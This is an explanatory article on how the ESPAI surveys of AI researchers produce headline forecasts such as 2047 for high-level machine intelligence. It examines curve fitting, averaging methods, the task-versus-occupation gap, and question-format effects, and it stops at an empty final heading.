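# How question wording and averaging methods determine the headline forecast in surveys of AI experts

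## How does an expert survey produce a single forecast?

News stories and policy papers often report some version of the claim that AI researchers see a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047. The date comes from the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has put to researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results of that round. Its abstract gives the original forecast, which is a 50% chance that unaided machines will outperform humans in every possible task by 2047 if science continues undisrupted.

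The research team calculated the year 2047 from answers to a survey that never asked about that year. Half of the people who received the question gave probabilities for dates 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, which in 2023 meant 2033, 2043 and 2063. The other half were given probabilities and supplied the dates. The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged about 1,700 of these curves, and found that the average crossed 50% in 2047. The headline forecast therefore depends on how the researchers define what is being forecast, ask the question, turn three numbers into a curve, combine the curves, choose which point on the combined curve to report, and word the result. Some of these choices move the date by decades and others hardly matter, but a reader who sees only the headline can't tell which.

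Researchers survey AI experts because there is no established method for predicting when a technology will match human abilities. Grace and colleagues treat their survey as one noisy source of evidence, alongside extrapolations of technical trends, economic models and forecasting markets. The respondents know the technology at first hand, but they are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and the team warns against treating their predictions as a reliable guide.

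### Whom ESPAI asks

AI Impacts surveys people who published at certain leading AI venues in the previous year, searching for their email addresses and writing to them individually. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. The invitation describes the topic only vaguely, as the future of AI progress, to reduce the chance that people with strong feelings about AI risk will be overrepresented. In 2023 the team offered everyone $50, after a pilot in which paid invitations drew a much better response.

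| Wave | Venues | Respondents | 50% year for machines doing every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2059, later restated as 2060 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, 15% of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace defends the 15% response rate as ordinary or better. In one analysis of 199 surveys, the median response rate was 26%, but the predicted rate for mailing lists of more than 20,000 names was only about 10%. A recent, similarly sized survey of AI researchers got 4%. The 2016 edition of AI Impacts' survey had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 edition.

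The survey team collected the latest wave's answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 under the title "Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10%), and that 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. The newest ESPAI date, 2042, therefore reflects what researchers thought in late 2024, more than 18 months before it was published.

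Who responds affects the forecast date, but wording, aggregation and reporting can shift it much further with the same sample. In 2023, people who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to take part, and those who did expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than the other respondents did. A perfectly representative sample would therefore probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

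ESPAI's random assignment of questions makes it possible to measure some of those shifts. The survey contains far more questions than anyone would be willing to answer, so the software gives each respondent a random selection, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of the sample. Several topics have two or three versions of the same question, which the software also assigns at random. The group that sees each version is therefore a random sample of all respondents, so a large gap between the groups' answers is probably due to differences between the questions rather than between the people.

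Because questions are assigned at random, the number of respondents in a news report is also usually not the number behind the forecast. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question that produced the 2047 forecast, and 774 answered the parallel question about occupations. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, so such smaller counts don't mean that respondents skipped questions or quit the survey, as some critics thought.

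### From a definition to three numbers

The 2047 forecast is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which ESPAI defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents did not see the phrase "human-level AI", and HLMI is a considerably stricter standard. A machine that equalled people at every task but cost more to run would not qualify, nor would one that beat them at nearly everything. However, the definition requires only that such machines be feasible, not that anyone use them, and it excludes any advantage that comes from simply being human, as in serving on a jury. Respondents also had to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. The same questionnaire asked other respondents about the full automation of labor (FAOL), a closely related milestone that covers all occupations instead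 of all tasks, and the 50% year for FAOL was 2116.

Each respondent then gave three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents were given the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and filled in the number of years. An answer of 5, 20 and 60 would mean a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 60. In the fixed-years framing, respondents were given the years and filled in the probabilities, perhaps 25%, 50% and 75%. The team randomly assigned half the sample to each format and kept each person in the same format throughout. The two formats produce noticeably different dates, although both are meant to measure the same beliefs, and the published forecast gives them equal weight.

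Some survey answers need cleaning before researchers can use them in calculations. Some people typed a calendar year where they should have entered a number of years, so the team subtracted 2023. Others gave probabilities that fell over time. The team threw those answers out, because the chance that an event has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. A few people wrote "never" or "infinity", which the team entered as 100,000,000 years.

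### From three numbers to one year

Three points don't give a probability for every year, so Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve as closely as possible to each person's points, using a standard family of curves known as gamma distributions. For each year, this cumulative curve gives the probability that the milestone has been reached by then. It starts at zero and can only rise, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The year in which it passes 50% is the respondent's 50% year, the date by which that person thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached.

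The team now has many hundreds of curves and wants one. Suppose that there were only three respondents, with these views.

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 50% | 75% | 85% | 10 years away |
| Respondent B | 25% | 50% | 60% | 20 years away |
| Respondent C | 0% | 1% | 5% | 100 years away |
| Mean of the three probabilities | 25% | 42% | 50% | 30 years away |

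One way to summarise them is to take the median of their own 50% years (10, 20 and 100), which is 20 years. Another is to take the mean, which is about 43 years. ESPAI's published forecasts up to 2023 instead use the mean of probabilities, which averages the probabilities that all respondents give for each year. The averages form a new cumulative curve, the aggregate forecast, which passes 50% after 30 years. The last row of the table shows this curve at three points.

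The same three people's answers have therefore produced forecasts of 20, 30 and 43 years, all calculated correctly. The median respondent's own 50% year shows where the middle of the group stands. The combined curve's 50% year is when the group's average probability reaches one half, and it need not match any respondent's own 50% year. In the example, A's probability has reached 85% by then, B's 60% and C's 5%.

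C's answer shows why a survey team might avoid averaging the dates. If C changed "100 years" to "never", entered as 100,000,000 years, the mean date would rise to more than 33 million years, while the median would stay at 20. The combined curve would hardly move either. C's probability at year 30 could fall only from 5% to zero, which would lower the average from 50% to about 48% and make the curve cross 50% slightly later. Grace and colleagues could therefore pick an arbitrary huge number for "never" and report that their analysis was insensitive to its value. The method still isn't neutral, because including C moves the group's date from 20 years to 30.

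An average also doesn't show how much the individual forecasts differ. The 2023 aggregate forecast gave the milestone a 10% chance by 2027. That figure would result if every researcher gave it a 10% chance, or if one in ten were certain of it and the rest ruled it out. The individual curves in the 2023 data varied widely. The confidence band around the combined curve was narrower than in 2022 even though respondents had not come closer to agreeing. Grace and colleagues explained that a larger sample had made the estimate of the average more precise.

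The same survey answers can produce different forecasts depending on how they are analyzed. The 2022 wave first yielded 2059, then 2060 when the team reran the analysis for the 2023 paper with small changes to the code and better data cleaning. That one-year difference is trivial, but larger changes to the method are possible. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced a new analysis of the 2023 answers by Tom Adamczewski, along with open code that lets anyone try other methods on the data.

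### What gets lost in the sentence

When Grace (2022) first presented the 2059 date, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, she attributed it to "a complicated aggregate forecast" and added that leaving out the answers about full automation of labor biased it. People who repeat such forecasts rarely include these qualifications. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes 2047 as "a median estimate", which most readers will take to mean the middle respondent's answer. In fact, 2047 is the year when the combined curve, which is a mean of the individual curves, reaches 50%. Statisticians also call that point a median, so the term is technically correct. The review also defines HLMI incorrectly, as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than doing every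 task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The confusion matters when readers compare surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an older survey, put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence at around 2040 to 2050, which was the median of respondents' estimates. ESPAI's 2047 is instead the year when the average of respondents' forecasts reaches 50%, so its closeness to the older result is weak evidence that the two groups of experts agreed.

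Journalists simplify the forecast further. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* rounded the date in its headline to "in 20years", although 2047 was 24 years after the survey. It mentioned the condition that science continues undisrupted only in the body of the article.

A forecast can be reported as a date or as the number of years remaining from the survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the date moved from 2061 to 2059, while the wait fell from 45 years to 37, which Grace presented as about eight years shorter. By the 2024 survey, the date had moved 19 years earlier than in 2016 and the wait had fallen by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Portfolio emphasized the second comparison. Both are correct, but the wait also shrinks as time passes, which accounts for six of the eight years it lost between 2016 and 2022.

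## Why do "all tasks" and "all occupations" give dates half a century apart?

ESPAI has two questions about when machines will outperform people at everything. In 2023, the forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The survey randomly assigned respondents to the questions, so the two groups were similar and the 69-year gap must come mainly from differences between the questions.

In the first survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) meant the two questions to measure the same thing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists the question about occupations as one of three ways of eliciting a forecast for HLMI, and calls it "logically similar" to the question about tasks. But when AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it remarked that the two questions had "as always" got very different answers.

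### What the two questions ask

HLMI requires machines that beat human workers on quality and cost at every task. FAOL applies the same standard to jobs. An occupation is fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labor arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". The question then restates the milestone in terms of machines that "could be built to carry out the task" in every occupation, again with better results and at a lower cost than people. Both definitions exclude advantages that come from being human and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

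A surgeon's job consists of examining patients, deciding whether to operate, operating, and dealing with whatever goes wrong. Deciding what to do next and fitting these pieces together are tasks too, and HLMI covers every task. Once machines can do all of them better and more cheaply than a surgeon, it's hard to see what could keep them from doing the whole job. The same reasoning applies to any other job, so reaching HLMI seems to mean that FAOL has already arrived. The FAOL question even refers to an occupation as "the task".

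Grace and colleagues are slightly more cautious. They write that people might naturally see occupations as complex tasks, bundles of tasks, or something closely connected with tasks, so HLMI would imply that FAOL has arrived or is close.

The reverse is less certain, because machines might be able to take over every occupation while people remained better at some task that nobody does for a living. So if either milestone is harder to reach, it should be HLMI, and its date should be later, but ESPAI's respondents put HLMI decades earlier.

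### The gap in each wave

| Wave | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years | Wait for FAOL divided by wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, and the last from Portfolio's account of the newest wave.

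Some of these dates vary by a year or two between sources, too little to matter beside a gap of 56 to 104 years. The 2022 date for HLMI is 2059 in AI Impacts' first analysis and 2060 in its second. The 2023 paper prints 2060 but still gives the wait as 37 years, which would make it 2059, and Portfolio uses 2059. The 2016 date for FAOL appears as both 2138 and 2136. The original paper gave the wait as 122 years in the text and 120 in the abstract, so 2136 probably comes from the rounded figure.

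The gap widened between 2016 and 2022 and has narrowed since, but it has never fallen below 50 years. Part of that change may be noise. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, compared with 774 in 2023, and a forecast date more than a century away can shift a lot when a few people change their answers.

The dates for HLMI and FAOL have moved closer together because both waits have shrunk, but respondents have not come to treat the two milestones as more alike. In 2016 the wait for FAOL was 2.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI, and by 2024 it was about four times as long.

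### The gap before any averaging

Combining answers into one curve can produce odd results, so we should check whether the gap also exists in the answers that people typed. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers from 2023. These are the median answers to each question.

| | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
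| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The gap is already 50 years in the raw answers, before any curve fitting or averaging, and it appears whether respondents gave years or probabilities. In the last two rows, the median respondent gave machines a 50% chance of mastering every task within 40 years, but only a 10% chance of mastering every occupation within 50 years.

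The combined curves understate the early part of the gap. They reach 10% in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, a decade apart, while the medians in the table are 35 years apart. Most people in the FAOL group gave very low probabilities for the next few decades, but a minority gave high ones, which raised the average.

Respondents also split more sharply over occupations than over tasks. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that their curves gave to FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The HLMI curves never showed such a strong split. A large group seems to have read the question about occupations as asking about something that might not happen for centuries, while another group answered more as people did about tasks, so the question didn't simply add 50 years to everyone's forecast.

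The gap also doesn't come from just one part of the sample. In 2016, respondents who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in 104, while those who had studied in North America expected them in 74 and 169 years.

### The assumption that science continues

Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the questions besides their definitions. One is that only people who received the HLMI question had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Anyone who received the FAOL question and worried about a world war or an economic collapse could have allowed for it by giving a later date.

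This would push the dates apart in the right direction, but it can't explain much of the gap. In the format with fixed years, the average probability that respondents gave for the next 10 years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. Suppose that the two milestones really are the same event, and that the condition is the only reason for the difference. Then the probability without the condition must be at least as large as the probability with it, multiplied by the chance that no disruption occurs:

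6.0% ≥ 18.3% × (chance of no disruption)

The chance of no disruption could then be at most 33%, so AI researchers would have to believe there is at least a 67% chance that a disaster will seriously set back science within 10 years. The 20-year averages, 34.7% and 12.3%, imply a chance of at least 65%. This calculation is rough because it treats a group's average as one person's belief, but the result is so extreme that the condition can account for only a small part of the gap.

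Respondents in the FAOL group also made forecasts for retail sales jobs, again without the condition, and their answers support the same conclusion. In the fixed-years format, the median chance of those jobs becoming automatable was 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073, compared with 2% and 10% for all occupations. People who expected a catastrophe to halt AI research would presumably have given lower probabilities for retail sales jobs too.

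### The hardest job

The other difference is what respondents did just before they answered. People in the FAOL group first gave dates for truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and give a date for it, before they reached the question about all occupations. People who received the HLMI question didn't do any of this.

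Full automation of labor can't come before the last job is automatable, so respondents who have just named and dated that job have a natural starting point for their next answer. In 2023 they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), medicine (56), management (49), and the arts, sport and media (39). Many of these AI researchers expected work much like their own to be among the last automated.

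AI experts give very late dates for automating their own profession. In the 2016 wave, respondents who had studied in Europe expected the job of AI researcher to be automated in 80 years, compared with 109 years for those who had studied in Asia and 124 for those who had studied in North America. All three groups expected truck driving to be automated in only 10 to 13 years. The regional figures rest on small samples, and the Asian group put AI researchers slightly later than all occupations, which is impossible because all occupations include AI research. But in every group, the forecast for that one job was late enough to account for most of the predicted wait for full automation.

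The change between 2022 and 2023 also fits this account. Grace and colleagues compared the average years that respondents gave for a 50% chance, leaving out the most extreme answers. FAOL moved about 38 years closer. The occupation that respondents had named as one of the last moved 32 years closer and AI researcher moved 22, while surgeon moved 6, retail salesperson 3, and truck driver hardly at all. FAOL therefore moved with the hardest occupations. This evidence is only suggestive, because the margins of error are wide and longer waits had more room to shrink.

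However, the same logic applies to tasks. Machines can't master every task until they master the hardest one, so a respondent who thought carefully about HLMI should also have looked for the hardest task and dated that. The explanation works only if people did this for occupations and not for tasks. The order of the questions plausibly explains why they would, since only the FAOL group had to name a last occupation. But everyone in that group answered the occupation questions first, so there is no comparison group to show how much the order mattered. A future wave could test this by asking half of the HLMI group to name and date a final task before giving a date for all tasks.

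### Why naming jobs might matter

Psychologists have a theory of how such an exercise could change an answer. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, from 1994, holds that people judge the probability of a description of an event, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. When people compare a claim A with its opposite B, they weigh up the support that comes to mind for each:

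judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of the support for claims A and B. Naming the parts of a category usually brings more support to mind than naming only the category, so people tend to judge death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" more likely than death from "a natural cause".

Naming the parts of a claim makes it seem more likely when any one of them would be enough to make it true. Because full automation requires every occupation to be automated, this condition applies to the opposite claim, that some occupation still needs people. A single occupation, such as surgery or AI research, would make that claim true. Naming difficult jobs therefore adds support to the claim that people will still be needed, which is consistent with what ESPAI found.

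Suppose a respondent initially gives each of the two claims about 2060 a support of 1. The judged probability of full automation is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. Thinking about surgeons, AI researchers and a job of the respondent's own choosing then raises the support for "some job is left" from 1 to 3, even though the respondent has learned nothing new about AI. The probability of full automation falls to 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%, and the year in which it reaches 50% moves later.

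Support theory correctly predicts the direction of the gap and explains why the two groups could differ even if everyone understood the definitions. It is still a conjecture as an explanation of the ESPAI results. The evidence for the theory comes from other kinds of question, and the survey's fixed order makes it impossible to separate this effect from anchoring on the date a respondent has just typed.

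### When a part comes later than the whole

The 2047 date may need explaining as much as the 2116 one. In 2023 some respondents also gave dates for individual tasks. VentureBeat lists the forecast for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, as 27 years away, although the forecast for every task was 24 years. The occupations of surgeon and AI researcher also come after "every task" in the chart of 2023 dates by Grace and colleagues.

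Taken literally, these forecasts can't all be right, because machines can't do everything better than people before they can do each particular thing. The mathematics example is the weaker one, because the difference is only three years and very few human workers could solve a Millennium Prize problem either. The occupations are harder to explain, although respondents dated them in the same part of the survey that produced the late date for FAOL. The contradiction is larger in the 2016 wave, where the respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to master every task in 30 years but the job of AI researcher in 109.

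People who see the phrase "every task" probably think of AI that is very capable in general and don't go through the hardest cases one by one. If so, the question about tasks gives dates that are too early for its own definition, and the question about occupations makes people take the word "all" more seriously. The data fit this explanation well but don't prove it, because different people answered the two questions, so no ESPAI respondent had to reconcile a date for all tasks with a later date for surgeons.

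Another result gives the earlier date some support. ESPAI respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than the 93 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues treat this as very rough evidence, since nobody knows how many areas of AI research have to reach human level before machines can do everything.

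### Feasibility and adoption

Some respondents may also have estimated when people will no longer work, which neither question asked about. The phrase "full automation of labor" suggests such a world, and reaching it would take longer than building the machines because companies, laws and customers all have to change. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, a Spanish-language news article, explains the two dates in a similar way. It attributes to the scientists the view that machines could surpass people at any task without all jobs disappearing immediately.

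That is true, but it doesn't explain the gap, because both questions exclude adoption. If a journalist can make this mistake after reading the results, a respondent who spends about 16 minutes on the whole survey could make it too. ESPAI has no question that would show how many respondents did.

Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, they say, the gap looks like a framing effect, in which different wordings of the same question get different answers. But respondents may see the two as less closely connected than Grace and colleagues do, or the other differences between the questions may have had a large effect. Portfolio reports that the team behind the 2024 wave still finds the cause unclear.

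They argue that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question can move the answers this much, even the average answer to any one version is not an accurate guide. Adamczewski regards "all tasks" and "all occupations" as versions of a single question and would pool the answers into one curve. Pooling yields a single date but doesn't show which group of respondents understood the question as intended.

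### Other surveys and forecasts

The definition of the milestone also changes the date by decades in surveys other than ESPAI. Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and reported the results in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They asked when machines would be able to do different shares of the tasks that people are currently paid to do. The median respondent thought that machines could already do about 22% of them, and expected 40% within 5 years and 60% within 10. The median forecasts gave an even chance of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50.

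Going from 90% to 99% of tasks therefore doubled the wait. The hardest-job explanation would lead us to expect this, because the last few tasks account for much of the time. The 99% forecast also makes ESPAI's dates for HLMI look early. It was fifty years from 2018, or 2068, while ESPAI's respondents put every task at 2061 in the 2016 survey and at 2060 in the 2022 survey. The comparison is loose, since the surveys reached different people and summarized their answers differently. Still, taken at face value, the dates imply that machines will be able to do all tasks seven or eight years before they can do 99% of them, which is impossible.

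Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit and update forecasts, has two questions about general AI with openly different definitions. The question on "weakly general AI" requires one system that can pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a language test and on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn a difficult Atari game. The question on the "first general AI system" requires much more, including passing a longer and more adversarial Turing test and directing a robot to assemble a complicated model car. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed a forecast of August 2028 for the weaker milestone, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900.

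Metaculus's two definitions differ far more than ESPAI's, but their forecast dates are about four years apart, and the harder milestone comes second, as it should. This may be partly because Metaculus forecasters can see both questions, compare them and revise their answers, while ESPAI's respondents see one version and answer it once. The choice of question still matters when quoting Metaculus. Grace and colleagues give a single Metaculus median each time, 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, although the site runs separate forecasts for weaker and stronger definitions of general AI.

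## Does it matter whether experts are asked for a year or a probability?

The 2047 forecast for HLMI combines two different results. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked for years (the fixed-probabilities framing) gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, 17 years away. Those asked for probabilities (the fixed-years framing) gave it a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two halves of the sample equally, and the combined curve reached 50% in 2047.

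The 17-year gap is much smaller than the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations, but larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 waves, which the paper reports in its abstract. Because the software assigned the formats at random, almost all of the 17-year gap must come from the format.

### Comparing the answers that people typed

The two formats are logically equivalent. Someone who thinks that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" in one format and "50%" in the other. More generally, if F(t) is a person's probability that HLMI arrives within t years, then

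F(20) ≥ 50% exactly when the person's 50% year is at most 20 years away.

The share of experts who give at least a 50% chance within 20 years should equal the share whose 50% year is 20 years away or less. If each question goes to a random half of the same sample, the two shares should match apart from some noise, and we can check this without fitting any curves.

The two ways of asking produce different forecasts for HLMI. Half of the people who gave years said there would be a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years or less. Among people who gave probabilities, the median was only 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. Adamczewski also published the 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers, which allow several more comparisons.

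| | People who supplied years | People who supplied probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **All tasks (HLMI)** | | |
| 15% of people give at least a 50% chance | within 7 years | within 10 years |
| Half of people give at least a 10% chance | within 5 years | within 10 years |
| Half of people give at least a 50% chance | within 20 years | within 40 years |
| 85% of people give at least a 10% chance | within 20 years | within 40 years |
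| **All occupations (FAOL)** | | |
| 15% of people give at least a 10% chance | within 10 years | within 10 years |
| Half of people give at least a 10% chance | within 40 years | within 50 years |

In three of the four HLMI rows, the wait is twice as long for the people who gave probabilities. The table may slightly overstate the difference, because ESPAI asked those people about only three specific years, and their probabilities might have reached some of these levels a little before the year shown. But the fitted curves also differ by a factor of two (34 years against 17), so ESPAI's choice of years doesn't fully explain the doubling.

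The answers about occupations are harder to compare because they concern different years as well as different probabilities. The median person who gave years put a 50% chance of FAOL at 70 years, while the median person who gave probabilities put the chance at only 10% within 50 years. The last row of the table compares the two groups at the same probability, and there the gap is 10 years. A straight line between the first group's 10% chance at 40 years and 50% chance at 70 years gives about 23% at 50 years, compared with the second group's 10%. The format still matters for FAOL, but these answers don't show anything like the doubling for HLMI.

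The effect is very large for the job of retail salesperson. People asked for probabilities gave medians of 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073. When others were asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of them answered 2043 or earlier, so a typical answer in the first format was close to the sceptical extreme in the second. For a 90% chance, even the 85th percentile of the years given was much earlier than 2073.

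People who received the same format also disagreed widely. The middle half of the probabilities for retail sales by 2043 ran from 30% to 90%. Format shifts the whole range of answers but doesn't account for most of the differences between individuals.

### Does the effect appear in every wave?

ESPAI has found the same effect since its first wave. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues report that the format affected the answers to all their prediction questions, and that they had already seen this in pilot studies. In subsequent waves, answers from people asked for probabilities again implied later dates than answers from people asked for years.

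The 2016 paper also uses a regression to estimate the size of the effect on HLMI forecasts, holding region, gender, seniority and citations constant. The coefficient for supplying years is −0.34 on a logarithmic scale, which means that respondents asked for years expected a wait about 29% shorter than those asked for probabilities (e^(−0.34) ≈ 0.71). The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.044), with a 95% interval from about 1% to about 49% shorter. Region mattered much more in the same regression. Respondents who had studied in North America expected a wait almost three times as long as those who had studied in Asia.

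The evidence is weaker for milestones that people expected soon. One commentator on the 2016 results compared ten milestones for which both formats produced a forecast about the next 10 years. People who gave probabilities had later forecasts for five, including transcribing speech and composing a Top 40 song. They had the same forecast for three and earlier forecasts for two. The commentator concluded that the survey alone didn't show a systematic effect.

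This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the effect appears everywhere, but ten milestones are too few to settle it. If the format made no difference, at least five of the seven untied comparisons would still favor later dates about 23% of the time. Only about 33 to 44 people answered each of these questions, so each side of a comparison has roughly 20 people. A moderate effect could easily go undetected in samples that small. The retail example from 2023 also shows that the effect can be large for a milestone that most people expect within 20 years.

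The question format can't explain why forecasts became earlier after 2022. ESPAI split respondents evenly between the two formats in both waves, and even the respondents who gave probabilities in 2023 forecast a shorter wait (34 years) than all respondents combined had in 2022 (37 years).

### Why would the format change the answer?

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first number that comes to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Numbers in a question about AI can also affect the answers. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly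 six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question included examples of low-probability events.

In ESPAI, people asked for probabilities are shown three years, and they may take those years as a hint about when the milestone is likely. If they do, the effect should differ for each of the three milestones above, so we can test this idea against them.

For retail sales, respondents were asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, which is late compared with the years people give when they choose their own. The forecasts were later too, as we would expect if respondents anchored on the years they were given.

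For HLMI, respondents who were asked for probabilities were given dates 10, 20 and 40 years away. Those who were asked for years gave median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, which cover much the same range. Anchoring on the dates offered should therefore make little difference, yet the forecast wait for HLMI was twice as long under one question format as under the other.

For full automation of labor (FAOL), respondents who chose their own years gave medians of 40, 70 and 100 years. The other respondents were given much earlier years (10, 20 and 50), so anchoring should have made their forecasts earlier, but their forecasts were the same or slightly later.

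Anchoring on the years therefore explains only one of the three results. The HLMI question uses 40 years where the other questions use 50, but that difference doesn't help explain the results either. It began as a mistake in an earlier wave, and the team kept it to keep the waves comparable.

People might instead anchor on a probability of 50%, and Tversky and Kahneman tested this in 1974. They asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and had them give values they thought had a 10% or a 90% chance of being too high. They then showed the median answers to a second group and asked for the odds. If the format made no difference, the second group should have given odds of 9 to 1. The median was 3 to 1, so people who supplied probabilities were much less confident than people who supplied quantities.

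This experiment is the closest match to ESPAI's two formats, but ESPAI's answers follow a different pattern. If people drift toward 50%, those who supply probabilities should give higher chances than those who supply years for early dates, when the milestone is unlikely, and lower chances for late dates. For HLMI, they gave lower chances throughout. Interpolating between the medians of the people who supplied years gives about a 23% chance within 10 years and 77% within 40, while the people who supplied probabilities gave 10% and 50%. A pull toward 50% could explain the difference at 40 years but not the one at 10.

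Psychologists have also found that people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories a question offers. ESPAI's three years divide the future into four periods, so an even spread would put the cumulative chances at 25%, 50% and 75%. The answers from people who supplied years imply almost exactly those chances for HLMI, so this tendency should have kept the results of the two formats close together. For FAOL, it should have made the people who supplied probabilities more optimistic than those who supplied years, but they weren't.

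Another explanation is that the two questions make people think about different things. To say how many years it will take for a milestone to reach a 50% chance, people have to imagine it happening and pick a date. When asked how likely it is within 20 years, they have to consider that it might not happen by then, so reasons for doubt may come to mind more easily. The probability question also lets someone who doubts that the milestone will ever happen type 0%, while the year question requires them to write "never" in a box meant for a number.

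If this explanation is right, people who supply probabilities should give later forecasts whatever years they are offered, which matches the direction of the effect for HLMI, FAOL and retail sales. But it doesn't predict the size of the effect or explain why it is so much larger for retail sales than for FAOL. This vagueness makes the explanation harder to contradict, and so easy to overrate. ESPAI kept each respondent in one format to avoid confusion, so the survey can't show what people would do if they saw that their answers in the two formats conflicted. Asking a small group for both, and then letting them revise, would be a useful test.

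### Which half of the sample should we believe?

Nobody has shown which format gives more accurate forecasts of AI. Grace and colleagues cite earlier psychological studies that found differences between the formats, but say this literature gives no clear guidance on which is more accurate. They therefore average the results from the two.

Tversky and Kahneman's experiment offers a little evidence for asking for probabilities. Some people supplied quantities, and the outcomes they had implicitly given a 10% chance occurred 24% of the time. Others supplied probabilities, and on average they gave 34% to outcomes that occurred 26% of the time, so they were too cautious but closer to the truth. But the questions were about facts such as distances, and the result may not apply to dates for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Scoring old AI forecasts against what happened would be more relevant,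 but it can only cover milestones whose dates have passed.

Adamczewski notes that if experts' answers depend this much on the format, one could say that their opinion is "undefined or unstable" and that the survey has no single belief to measure. He still thinks that combining the formats is necessary to get a useful result. He adds that researchers who object to combining tasks and occupations should, by the same argument, object to combining the two formats, and ESPAI's main forecasts have always combined them.

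Averaging is sensible when we don't know which format is better, but it doesn't remove the bias. If only one format were accurate, the average would still be wrong. The survey team chose to weight the formats equally, and different weights could put the 2023 forecast for HLMI anywhere from 2040 to 2057 using the same answers.

The choice also affects comparisons with other surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so the fairest comparison is with the half of ESPAI respondents who were also asked for years. In 2023 those respondents put HLMI at 2040, compared with 2047 for the full survey, although the two surveys still define HLMI and average the answers differently.

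### What happens when experts choose from a list?

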